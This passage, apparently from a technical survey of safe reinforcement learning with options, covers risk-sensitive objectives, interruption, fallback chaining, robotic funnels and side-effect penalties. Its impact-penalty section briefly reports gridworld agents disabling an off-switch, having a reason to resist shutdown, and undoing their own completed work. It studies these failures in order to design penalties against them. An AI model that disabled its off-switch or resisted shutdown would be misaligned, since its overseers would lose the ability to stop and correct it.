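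In the 2018 version, the agents also learned to balance a pole on a cart, earning a point for every step the pole stayed up. Agents with the best penalty weight, 0.25, learned faster and with less variance than agents without the penalty. But the cart-pole simulator is deterministic and its reward is constant, so an agent with exact value estimates would have almost no temporal-difference error. The penalty must have responded mostly to errors in the agent's own estimates, which divided the pole's angle into only three bins. The journal version replaced this test with a square containing a puddle of random rewards, which the agent learned to go around.

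The last test used three Atari games. The table gives the average score over 100 games in each of five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Game | No penalty | Best weight | Weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,285 ± 757 | 2,711 ± 599 (weight 0.10) | 2,290 ± 855 |
| Amidar | 761 ± 204 | 925 ± 212 (weight 0.10) | 459 ± 108 |
| Q\*bert | 16,881 ± 6,107 | 17,642 ± 3,347 (weight 0.05) | 298 ± 134 |

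The best penalty weight raised the score in all three games and made it steadier in two. However, Jain and colleagues chose each game's weight using those same scores, and the results are sensitive to the weight. In Amidar, a weight of 0.05 scored 569, worse than no penalty. In Q\*bert, raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.15 cut the score from 14,490 to 1,478. The best weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the value but quadruples the variance.

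In a sampled game of Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with the penalty ate the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and it survived longer. Jain and colleagues took this to mean that the agent better understood where the variability in reward comes from. The result is odd for a penalty on surprise, since power pellets also bring the chance of unpredictable bonus points. The test scores count game points and don't show how often the agents did anything dangerous.

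### Preparing for the wrong model

Safe Option-Critic deals with randomness in a world the agent can sample. Options often learn in a simulator, and the real robot may be heavier or the real floor more slippery. Suppose a robot will work in a building whose floor is wet with probability 10%, and it has three ways to cross a hall:

| Option | Return, dry floor | Return, wet floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
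| Run | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Walk | 7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Crawl | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best average comes from running, and the best worst case from crawling. Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, train for the worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains all the models the designer considers plausible. During training, the algorithm values each step using the least favourable model in the set. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the worst case.

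The experiments used a cart and pole, with poles from 0.5 to 5 m long, and a two-link arm that must swing itself up, with different masses. The agents acted only with the shortest pole and the lightest arm, and each robust update used the worst of five sampled models. With a simple linear learner, the robust training was unnecessary. The agent had two options, one pushing left and one pushing right, each covering about half of the state space. Ordinary training on the 0.5 m pole produced options that also balanced every longer pole. A longer pole moves the system to a slightly different state, but the same push is usually still right there.

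With deep neural networks, the options were no longer robust without worst-case training. A network with a separate output layer for each task learned both tasks, but its performance fell as the pole or the arm changed, most severely with the pole. The version with worst-case training handled the whole range. Each "option" in this test was a policy for one task, so the result is more about robust neural networks than about sequencing long behaviours.

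The worst case can also be worse than any that could really occur, because the algorithm picks the least favourable model separately in every state. The agent therefore prepares for a pole that could change length as it moves.

### Limiting the worst tenth of runs

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, criticise worst-case options as overly conservative, because they prepare for the worst model however unlikely it is. Their own method minimises the average loss $C$ (the negative of the return), but limits conditional value at risk, which Lu and colleagues applied to cost:

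$$\min \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le \zeta$$

Both averages weight each plausible model by its probability. In the hall, suppose that the worst tenth of episodes must return at least 0 on average. If the floor has a 10% chance of being wet, the worst tenth are the wet episodes, so the robot walks. If the chance is only 1%, the worst tenth contains nine dry episodes for every wet one. Running returns 7 on average in that tenth, so the robot runs. A worst-case method makes the robot crawl in both buildings.

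To train for this, the algorithm keeps a threshold $v$ that marks where the bad runs begin, and adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.1}\max(0,\, C - v)$$

to the loss at the end of the run, where $\lambda$ is the usual adjustable multiplier. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each point of loss beyond $v$ counts as six. The state includes a running total of the loss, as it does for a cost budget, so the agent can act differently in a run that is already going badly. The extra loss enters all three updates, for the intra-option policies, the policy over options and the termination conditions. Options can therefore learn to end early because continuing is risky, which Safe Option-Critic's termination update doesn't teach them.

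Hiraoka and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: a runner, a walker, and a hopper that had to get past a slippery block. Mass, friction and other properties varied either continuously or between a common and a rare setting, which gave six environments. They compared the method with training for the average, training for the worst model, and training only on the worst tenth of runs. In each environment, they set a demanding limit $\zeta$, equal to the best result that any of these three alternatives had achieved on the worst tenth. The new method met the limit in at least 35 of 36 training runs in each environment. It also had a better average than the two methods that train only for bad cases.

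A hopper agent trained for average performance leaned forward and jumped the block easily on normal ground, but fell in the rare cases when the ground was slippery. The agent trained with the limit kept its body upright. It hopped onto the block and slid across on normal ground, and stopped in front of the block on slippery ground. Stopping there is much like using a fallback option, though nobody designed it as one, and nothing guarantees that the hopper can stop from every state.

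The method's theory assumes that the unknown property is drawn anew in each state, but a heavy robot stays heavy for the whole run. Redrawing the property lets good and bad draws partly cancel out, which makes the worst runs look milder than they are. Hiraoka and colleagues also suggest drawing it once per simulated run, which avoids this problem. They don't compare options with a single policy under the same limit, so their experiments show that the limit helps options but don't test whether options help to meet it.

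### When consistency isn't safety

All three methods measure danger by its effect on the return, and some harm has no effect on it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a flower bed, which always returns 5 points, because the reward ignores flowers. Or it can use the pavement, where it returns 3.5 or 7.5 with equal probability, depending on how crowded it is. The pavement's average is 5.5 and its variance is 4. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it scores

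$$5.5 - 0.2 \times 4 = 4.7$$

so the robot drives through the flowers. It does the same at any weight above 0.125. A worst-case method makes the same choice, since 5 is more than 3.5, and so does a rule that the worst tenth of runs must average at least 4. An agent that simply maximised its expected return would have kept to the pavement.

A variance penalty also lowers an option's score for unusually good outcomes. An option that returns 5 nine times in ten and 15 otherwise is never worse than one that always returns 5. Its average is 6 and its variance is 9, so with a penalty weight of 0.2 it scores 4.2, below the constant option's 5. The other two methods avoid this problem because they penalize only bad outcomes.

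Consistency is a good proxy for safety when harm appears in the reward as a large, occasional loss. Dashing along the stairwell gives the delivery robot an expected return about 6 points higher than docking carefully, but it carries a small risk of a heavily penalized fall. The variance of its return is about 229, compared with about 7 for careful docking. Penalizing this variance with any weight above 0.027 makes the robot dock carefully.

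But suppose the designer forgot to penalise falls, so that a fall just ends the run. The dash then has an average of 16.64 and a variance of 6.4, while careful docking has a lower average and a variance of 7.4 because the wheels may slip. No weight on variance will make the robot choose careful docking, because the dash is better on both measures.

In some work, consistency is itself the goal. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) gives the example of manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability. Where the concern is harm, the designer can measure it separately and be cautious about that measure. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits conditional value at risk on a cost signal instead of the reward. If driving through the flower bed has a cost, a policy that does so every time incurs that cost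 every time.

These recent methods train single policies, and research on risk seems to have moved in that direction since the work on options. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compared several ways of being cautious on two long maze tasks. In one maze, training on the average return succeeded 38% of the time and training on conditional value at risk succeeded 54% of the time, though with a wide spread between runs. The paper's method, which smoothly reweights the whole distribution of returns, did best on both tasks. The paper reports that focusing on the tail of the distribution can make an agent overly conservative.

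None of these objectives helps with a danger that the agent has hardly seen. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a car that learns from recorded data and can take a shortcut through three hazardous cells. Each cell carries a 10% crash risk, so about 27% of drives through the shortcut end in a crash. If the data contain five visits to each cell, there is a 21% chance that they include no crash. An agent that estimates the risk directly from such data puts it at zero, and a limit on the worst runs doesn't stop it from taking the shortcut. In the experiment, this kind of agent was unsafe as long as the data contained few observations of the hazard. An agent that planned for the highest crash probability compatible with the data avoided the shortcut throughout.

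## Ending, interrupting and chaining options safely

An option trained to be cautious can still cause an accident if it continues after the situation has changed or ends in a state that no other option can handle.

### Committing to a sequence

If each step of a five-step macro-action has a 10% chance of not going as planned, the whole sequence goes as planned with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With ten steps, the probability falls to about 35%.

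An option can use feedback to retry a failed step, as careful docking does when the wheels slip. If a failed step leaves the agent where it was, the option completes the five steps within eight attempts 99.5% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the failed step is itself the accident, such as a fall down the stairs, so the option then needs a route on which mistakes are harmless.

An ordinary option can adjust how it pursues its goal, but it can't switch to a different goal. A robot on its way to the dock can recover from a slipping wheel, but it keeps heading for the dock even if another robot has just parked there, because the policy over options doesn't choose again until the option ends.

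### The interruption theorem

The obvious remedy is to reconsider the choice at every step. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected return, provided the agent knows the values exactly. As in option-critic, the agent compares the value of continuing, $Q^\mu(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, which for a policy over options $\mu$ is

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{q} \mu(q \mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,q)$$

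Letting each option also end wherever $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$, while keeping $\mu$ the same, gives behaviour that is at least as good from every state, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might happen.

Suppose the agent uses one of the new options once and then returns to its old behaviour. Runs without an interruption are unchanged. In the other runs, the expected return from the point of interruption is $V^\mu(s)$ instead of the smaller $Q^\mu(s,o)$. Using a new option once therefore can't lower the expected return, and the same argument applies to every later choice.

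Interrupting options can bring a large gain. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. Going from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. An agent that can interrupt its controllers cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, while the best possible path takes 425. Interrupting needs almost no extra computation, because planning over the landmarks has already produced the values.

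In a second example, a mass must move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller stops it at position 1, and another, which can start anywhere beyond 0.5, stops it at 2. Without interruption, the mass has to come to rest at 1 first, and the trip takes over 200 steps. Interruption lets the second controller take over while the mass is still moving, which shortens the trip to 121 steps.

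In the second result, the original plan passed through a state of rest, where nothing bad could happen if the second controller failed to start. The faster plan produced by interruption skips that state. An engineer who had tested the second controller only from rest would now be running it from untested states.

### Why higher value doesn't mean safer

The theorem is about expected return, so an interruption can raise both value and risk. In a version of the corridor example, the delivery robot can make the risky dash along the stairwell only from the cell next to the stairwell. When it reaches that cell during careful docking, continuing is worth 12.04 points and dashing is worth 14.84, so a robot that interrupts will dash. Interrupting raises its value at the start of the corridor from 8.89 to 11.29, consistent with the theorem, but also raises its chance of falling from 0 to 2%.

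Learned values add a second problem, because frequent reconsideration creates more opportunities for errors in the estimates to do harm. A lane change may take 20 control steps, and the agent compares the values at each one. If estimation errors make it wrongly abandon the change with 5% probability at each step, independently, only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of lane changes are completed. An agent that committed to the lane change would compare the values only once. Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, so the true figure could be better or much worse.

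Such errors are more dangerous partway through a manoeuvre. By the middle of a lane change, the driver behind in the old lane may have closed the gap, so that going back is more dangerous than either lane was at the start. An aircraft can take off again just after touching down, but once it has slowed, the remaining runway is too short. Pilots generally commit to stopping once they select reverse thrust. An exact value function would account for these changes in risk, but a learned one does so only if its training data contain enough abandoned lane changes and landings, which are rare in normal operation.

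Under the theorem, the agent may end an option where choosing again has higher value, but it doesn't have to. A designer can therefore forbid interruptions at dangerous points and still keep the guarantee that performance doesn't fall. A sensible rule is to allow interruptions only in states where the next option is safe to start. A safety layer that has detected danger, however, needs to be able to interrupt even when choosing again doesn't have higher value.

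### Working backwards through a chain

An option is safe to start only if it breaks no rule while it runs. Every state where it may end must also be in the terminal safe set or in the initiation set of another safe option.

A delivery drone carries a parcel that is too heavy to bring back. It has three options:

| Option | Starts | Battery used, at most | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly out | at the base | 50% | at the customer, with the parcel |
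| Deliver | at the customer, with the parcel | 15% | at the customer, without the parcel |
| Fly home | at the customer, without the parcel | 40% | at the base |

A drone that starts with a full battery may not have enough charge to get home, even if each option seems safe when checked separately. A typical trip uses 85% of the battery, and the options for flying to the customer, delivering the parcel and flying home need a charge of 50%, 15% and 40%. On a windy day, the drone may reach the customer with 50% left and have 35% after the delivery, which isn't enough to fly home.

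The backward computation starts from the base, where the drone can stay indefinitely:

1. "Fly home" ends at the base, so it is safe with a charge of at least 40%.
2. "Deliver" has to leave 40%, so it needs 55%.
3. "Fly out" has to leave 55%, so it needs 105%. No battery holds that much, and the designer has to remove the option.

The drone now never leaves the base, but adding a fallback option at the end of the chain can make the earlier options usable again. Suppose the drone can also land beside the customer, with or without the parcel, and wait for collection, which takes at most 5% of its battery. Then "deliver" needs only 20% and "fly out" only 55%. After the delivery, the drone flies home if it has at least 40% left and otherwise lands. However, it depends on that landing spot from takeoff, so the check is no longer valid if the customer's field floods during the flight.

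For any set of options, let $E_o(s)$ be the set of states in which option $o$ may end if it starts in $s$, and let $I_o^{0}$ be the states from which $o$ breaks no rule while it runs. Each round of the computation keeps only the states from which every ending is covered:

$$I_o^{k+1} = \Big\{ s \in I_o^{k} : E_o(s) \subseteq S_{\text{term}} \cup \bigcup_{o'} I_{o'}^{k} \Big\}$$

The computation stops when a round removes nothing, and the designer then deletes every option whose initiation set is empty. Whenever one of the remaining options ends, the agent can either stay safely in the state it has reached or start another option that has passed the same test.

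This computation resembles the construction of the recoverable set, but it uses whole options instead of single steps and removes states instead of adding them. It therefore keeps loops, such as a robot that patrols between two rooms forever and never reaches a terminal safe state. It also accounts for what happens after an option terminates, which option safety does not cover. For example, it rules out "hold this speed for one second" in every state from which the option would end too close to an obstacle to brake.

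### Funnels in robotics

Roboticists used this kind of chaining before the term "options" was in use. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, used a robot arm that keeps a ball in the air with a flat paddle. The arm had to catch a thrown ball, move it past an obstacle and bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen place. It couldn't carry the ball past the obstacle on the paddle, so it had to bat the ball past.

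In one ball-control system, each controller draws the ball towards one goal point from a limited region around it. The controller acts like a funnel, which guides sand falling anywhere inside its rim to the opening at the bottom. One controller prepares another if its goal point lies inside the other's region. The method starts with the controller that brings the ball to its final resting place and works backwards through these links, assigning each state to a single controller. If several controllers' regions contain a state, the method assigns it to the one nearest the end of the chain.

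The ball moves down through the regions until it reaches the goal. The robot stores no plan, so if something knocks the ball away, the controller for the ball's new position takes over, as long as the ball is still in one of the regions. If a bounce takes the ball nearer to the goal, the robot skips the controllers in between. In the language of options, the robot interrupts at every opportunity, but it only switches to a controller whose region contains the current state. Each controller keeps the ball inside its own region, so if no region touches the obstacle, the ball can't hit it.

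This depends on knowing the regions. Burridge and colleagues used cautious approximations for a robot whose juggling they had already studied for years. Tedrake and colleagues later automated this step with an algorithm called LQR-trees. *LQR-trees with Sampling Based Exploration of the State Space* (Fejlek and Ratschan, 2023) describes it as a tree of example trajectories, each with a feedback controller. LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that trades off deviation from a path against effort. The algorithm grows the tree backwards from the goal and calculates a funnel around each trajectory. If a funnel's outlet lies inside the inlet of the next, the two guarantees combine.

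A longer option can have a larger initiation set, because it has more time to correct errors before it hands over. Suppose a controller halves the drone's distance from its path every second and works up to 6 m away, and the next funnel's inlet has a radius of 1 m. An option that runs for two seconds can start up to 4 m from the path. One that runs for three seconds could in theory start 8 m away, but the controller's limit reduces this to 6 m.

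Sum-of-squares programming is the usual way to prove that a real funnel is valid. It shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (2012) designs the controllers to make the funnels as large as possible, so that fewer are needed to cover the same space. The paper tested the funnels on a double pendulum with limited torque, which had to swing itself up and balance, and describes this as the first hardware validation of such funnels.

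*Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) reports that computation is still the bottleneck. It avoids some of that computation by making the ideal paths of successive funnels meet at the same point, so a robot doesn't have to check during planning whether each funnel fits into the next. *Reactive Gait Composition with Stability* (2023), on walking robots among moving obstacles, notes that LQR-trees can't handle an environment that is only partly known in advance, because recomputing them while the robot is moving takes too long.

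### Learning where an option works

An agent without a model can learn initiation sets from experience. *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) introduces deep skill chaining, in which the agent first learns an option that reaches the goal. It then learns a second option that aims to reach the first one's initiation set, and continues backwards until the starting state is in some option's initiation set.

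An initiation set can be learned by running the option from many states and training a classifier to predict success, but this works poorly while the option is still learning. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Early failures stay in the data after the option has improved. A state that the classifier has excluded gets no new attempts, so the option can't improve there or show that it already has. The set mostly shrinks, and Klissarov and colleagues describe the result as overly conservative. The agent avoids these states because of outdated evidence rather than current danger.

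Their alternative estimates the probability that the current version of the option reaches its subgoal from each state within a time limit. It learns this like a value function, with a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and no discount. The initiation set contains the states where this estimate $V(s)$ exceeds a threshold. A variant keeps the classifier but weights its examples, so that a recorded failure has weight $1 - V(s)$. If the option now succeeds from a state 90% of the time, an old failure there has a weight of 0.1.

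In a four-room grid and on the first screen of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, both versions learned larger and more accurate initiation sets than the plain classifier, whose accuracy fell as the options improved. In simulated robot tasks, the agent had to learn which of 250 starting grips would let it open a door, flip a lever or move a slider. Only the weighted classifier consistently achieved a success rate above 50% on the lever and the slider. In a maze for a four-legged robot, deep skill chaining failed with the plain classifier when the sets depended on all 30 state variables. It solved the maze with either new version, in results averaged over five runs.

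These experiments measure whether an option reaches its subgoal, not what it damages on the way. Two features of the method would also be risky on a real machine. The agent may start an option anywhere until the option has succeeded five times. And to stop the sets of allowed starting states from shrinking, Bagaria and colleagues add a bonus $B(s)$ for states where the option might still improve, so a state is included when $V(s) + B(s) > T$. In one version, the bonus is $c/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ attempts. With $c = 0.5$, 25 attempts and an estimated success rate of 85%, the total is 0.95, which exceeds a threshold of 0.9. For a fallback option, the designer should subtract the bonus instead, which gives 0.75 and keeps the state out of the set until there is more evidence.

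A chain of options can also miss a threshold that each option meets. If five options each succeed with probability 0.9, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time, as with the five-step macro-action.

*Learning Skills to Navigate without a Master* (Dukkipati, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) builds the chain in the other direction. The agent trains one option until it is good enough, then freezes it. It trains the next option only in states where the first would end, and that option earns a reward for getting back to states the first can handle. Later options therefore act much like fallbacks for earlier ones, and freezing avoids out-of-date evidence. The only other reward is −1 when an episode ends, for instance in a collision. The method outperformed a standard single-policy method in a 3D navigation simulator, a driving simulator and an Atari game. But its boundaries are learned classifiers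 and the agent has a limited number of options, so some states may have no option that can handle them.

### The price of long options

The deliberation cost, the usual remedy for learned options that shrink to single steps, comes from Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*. The agent pays $\eta$ each time an option ends. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average cost per step is

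$$(1 - \gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an option that always ends after one step incurs a penalty of $\eta$ per step, and one with $\kappa = 0.9$ incurs about $0.11\,\eta$ per step. During training, $\eta$ is also the margin by which choosing again must be better than continuing the current option.

Without this cost, the options in their Atari experiments soon ended at every step. With it, the agent in *Amidar*, a game played on a grid of paths, kept the same option along a path and mostly ended it at junctions. With one of the better settings, $\eta = 0.02$, the score rose from 512 to 880 in *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. With $\eta = 0.03$, the scores were 854 and 13,490. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to find it by trial.

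The margin applies whatever the reason for leaving, including danger. Suppose two options are equally good, except that continuing the current one carries an extra probability $p$ of a collision with a 100-point penalty. Continuing is worth $100p$ points less, so with $\eta = 2$ the agent learns to leave only if $p$ is above 2%. In general, the margin makes the agent accept an extra risk of up to $\eta$ divided by the penalty for the accident. Removing the margin for switches to the fallback would avoid this, and so would a safety layer that doesn't use these values.

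Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed charge with one that depends on the state. The target for the cost is the amount by which the current option is better than its best alternative, or zero if it isn't better. An agent with accurate values therefore pays nothing to leave an option that has become the worse choice. They compared this with other rules in a four-room grid, with ten training runs for each:

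| Deliberation cost | Steps to the goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls as the option gets longer | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The rule that rewards length produced very long options, and the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal as it did with no cost. In a second task, a ball had to reach a target among obstacles, and the researchers moved the target halfway through training. In the next ten attempts, the agent with the opportunity cost succeeded 52% of the time, against 18% for the fixed cost and 15% for the cost based on length. The spread between runs was around 30 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, one would expect overcommitted options to adapt slowly, and a robot in changing surroundings has the same problem.

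When two options are almost equally good, the opportunity cost is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates can make the agent switch back and forth between them. The method also assumes that every option can start in every state. Ammoura and colleagues note that restricted initiation sets would require an extension for states with no alternative available.

### Rules for time limits and switching

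An option needs a maximum duration because its termination condition may never come true, for example if a faulty sensor doesn't register the dock. The limit should rarely affect normal runs. A limit of ten steps would cut off about one careful docking in 300, always in the corridor, where stopping is harmless. But a time limit interrupts the option, so it needs the same check as any other ending. If it expires during a lane change, the agent should run an ending verified in advance, not just hand control back to the task policy.

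Switching between the task policy and the fallback needs separate thresholds for starting and ending the fallback. For example, suppose a robot's task policy moves it towards a shelf behind a person at 0.1 m per step, and its fallback backs away at the same speed. If the fallback runs whenever the person is less than 1.5 m away, the robot moves to 1.4 m, back to 1.5 m, then forward again, changing direction at every step. If the fallback starts below 1.5 m but ends only at 2 m, the robot changes direction every six steps and keeps a larger distance on average. It still doesn't reach the shelf, and would need another option to do so, such as going around the person. The designer should separate the thresholds by making the fallback end later, never by making it start later.

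Rapid alternation can be dangerous in itself. Control engineers have long known that switching quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. Let each controller have its own measure of how far the system is from rest, which decays as $e^{-0.5t}$ while that controller runs, with $t$ in seconds. If the two measures can differ by a factor of 2, a switch may double the deviation. The deviation shrinks overall if the system stays with each controller for a time $\tau$ such that

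$$2\,e^{-0.5\tau} < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tau > \frac{\ln 2}{0.5} \approx 1.4 \text{ seconds}$$

A learned task policy usually has no such measure, so engineers have to find the minimum time by testing. In a safety layer, the minimum should apply only to the fallback, which keeps control for at least that long before the task policy returns, because a minimum time for the task policy would stop the fallback from taking over when it is needed.

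## Measuring caution against a default policy

The methods described so far need a designer to state the dangers in advance, as forbidden states, costs or losses of reward. If nobody thinks of the flower bed, the delivery robot drives through it. An impact penalty instead lowers the agent's reward according to how much the world after its action differs from the world a default policy would have produced. The designer no longer has to list every kind of damage but does have to choose the default. Researchers first used the single action "do nothing" as the default, and its failures led them to defaults that last many steps.

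### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two choices. One is the default state $s'_t$, and the other is a measure $d$ of how far the actual state $s_t$ is from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

With a suitable weight $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot would save by breaking a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

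Let $R(x;y)$ be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state $x$ to state $y$. (A discounted version also counts the time this takes.) The simplest measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the default state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step, so a robot that has broken one vase can break 99 more for free. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

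$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a room holds ten vases and the state is a list of which ones are broken. At the start, the robot can reach all 1,024 states. After breaking one vase, it can no longer reach the half in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75. Each further vase adds less, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. Putting all the weight equally on the ten states with exactly one intact vase would add 0.1 to the penalty for each broken vase, but the designer would then have to specify what matters after all.

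In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. After either route, the agent can't restore the starting state exactly, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simplest measure gives both routes a penalty of 1, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one. The results are averages over 20 runs, and the researchers tuned $\beta$ using a safety score hidden from the agent. The designer of a real robot wouldn't have such a score. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it doesn't scale beyond toy problems.

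### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could earn under the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

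$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The auxiliary rewards can be random, because a crate wedged in a corner lowers the attainable return for almost any reward that depends on the crate. Five random reward functions were enough for the penalty to work. The denominator makes $\lambda$ easier to set. Reaching the goal ends the run and reduces every $Q_i$ to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and a goal worth 1 point yields $1-\lambda$ after the penalty. The agent still goes to the goal at the paper's standard setting of 0.67, but never does if $\lambda$ is above 1.

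This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does so can achieve more than one that has been shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also discourages useful changes.

### Doing nothing, and for how long

The most obvious default is the starting state. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so agents using either relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure with this default took the sushi off the belt.

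Comparing with a whole run of doing nothing avoids this, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

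The third default starts from the agent's previous state and assumes that the agent did nothing for just the last step. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it. This default misses delayed effects. Suppose the delivery robot lets go of a trolley at the top of a ramp, and three steps later the trolley falls down the stairwell. Immediately after the release, the robot can still catch the trolley, so every state is reachable and the penalty is 0. One step later, the trolley would be rolling even if the robot did nothing, so the default includes the rolling, and the robot is never penalized for the wrecked trolley.

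Inaction rollouts fix this by predicting what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the default state. In the first prediction the trolley is wrecked from the third step, and in the second the robot is still holding it. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, which misses any damage after that. Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all later steps, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ on step $k$. If half of all states have an intact trolley and $\gamma = 0.9$, their penalty for letting go is $0.5 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.36$.

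A rollout turns "do nothing" from a single action into a macro-action. The weighted version is an option that always does nothing and ends with probability $1-\gamma$ in every state, so it stops after exactly $k$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. The penalty compares the states where this option would end.

Turner and colleagues tested the variants in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent should reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it should leave a rescued vase alone.

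| Default | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Whole run of doing nothing | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Doing nothing for one step | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Doing nothing for one step, with rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

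The off-switch also has a delayed effect. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch first. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so under an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on, it loses only 1 point by waiting. Compared with being shut down, disabling the switch is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 points with the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.996. A comparison captures this difference only if it continues the inaction until the shutdown.

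### Undoing side effects without undoing the task

A rollout-based penalty applies to a delayed effect when the agent sets it in motion, but gives the agent no reason to prevent it afterwards. Suppose a car accelerates towards a crossing and will hit a pedestrian there unless it brakes or steers, and that the collision counts as an impact of 40. The car receives a penalty of 40 when it accelerates, because the rollout ends in a collision. From then on, the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking adds another 40 if the penalty counts every change from the default. If the penalty counts only losses, braking adds nothing but still delays the car.

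If the default is to do nothing for the whole run, the car stays parked and the pedestrian lives, so braking removes the penalty. But this default also leads the agent to put the vase back on the belt. An agent should undo its side effects and keep the results of its task, and neither default distinguishes between them.

The reward function can make that distinction. If the agent earns a point for every step on which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points for rescuing it, putting the vase back loses reward. A designer who can't change the reward can restart the do-nothing run from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the default. This works only if rewards arrive for finished tasks, since a small reward along the way would also erase the record of side effects. The state also has to include the time since the last restart.

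The default is meant to filter out changes the agent didn't cause. Penalising deviations only when the default outcome is good would require information about each environment to judge what should happen. The present state doesn't work as the default, because shutdown would then count as a large change and the agent would have a reason to resist it.

The comparison with the default policy can also restart each time an option starts. The default then runs for as long as the option lasts, and the agent is penalized once, when the option ends, for any difference from the default's outcome. A robot whose option is "go to the shop" then has a reason to close the front door behind it, because it is penalized if the door is still open at the end but not for opening it briefly. The car likewise has a reason to brake for the pedestrian. An agent that has finished the option "rescue the vase" has no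 reason to put the vase back, because the next comparison starts with the vase already safe.

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. test penalties on single actions, so the case for penalizing whole options rests on argument, not on their experiments. The penalty also depends on where options end. If "open the door" is its own option, the open door becomes part of the default for the next one. Comparing outcomes at the end of an option requires a rollout to catch delayed effects, and it misses harm that the agent causes and repairs before the option ends.

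### When doing nothing is dangerous

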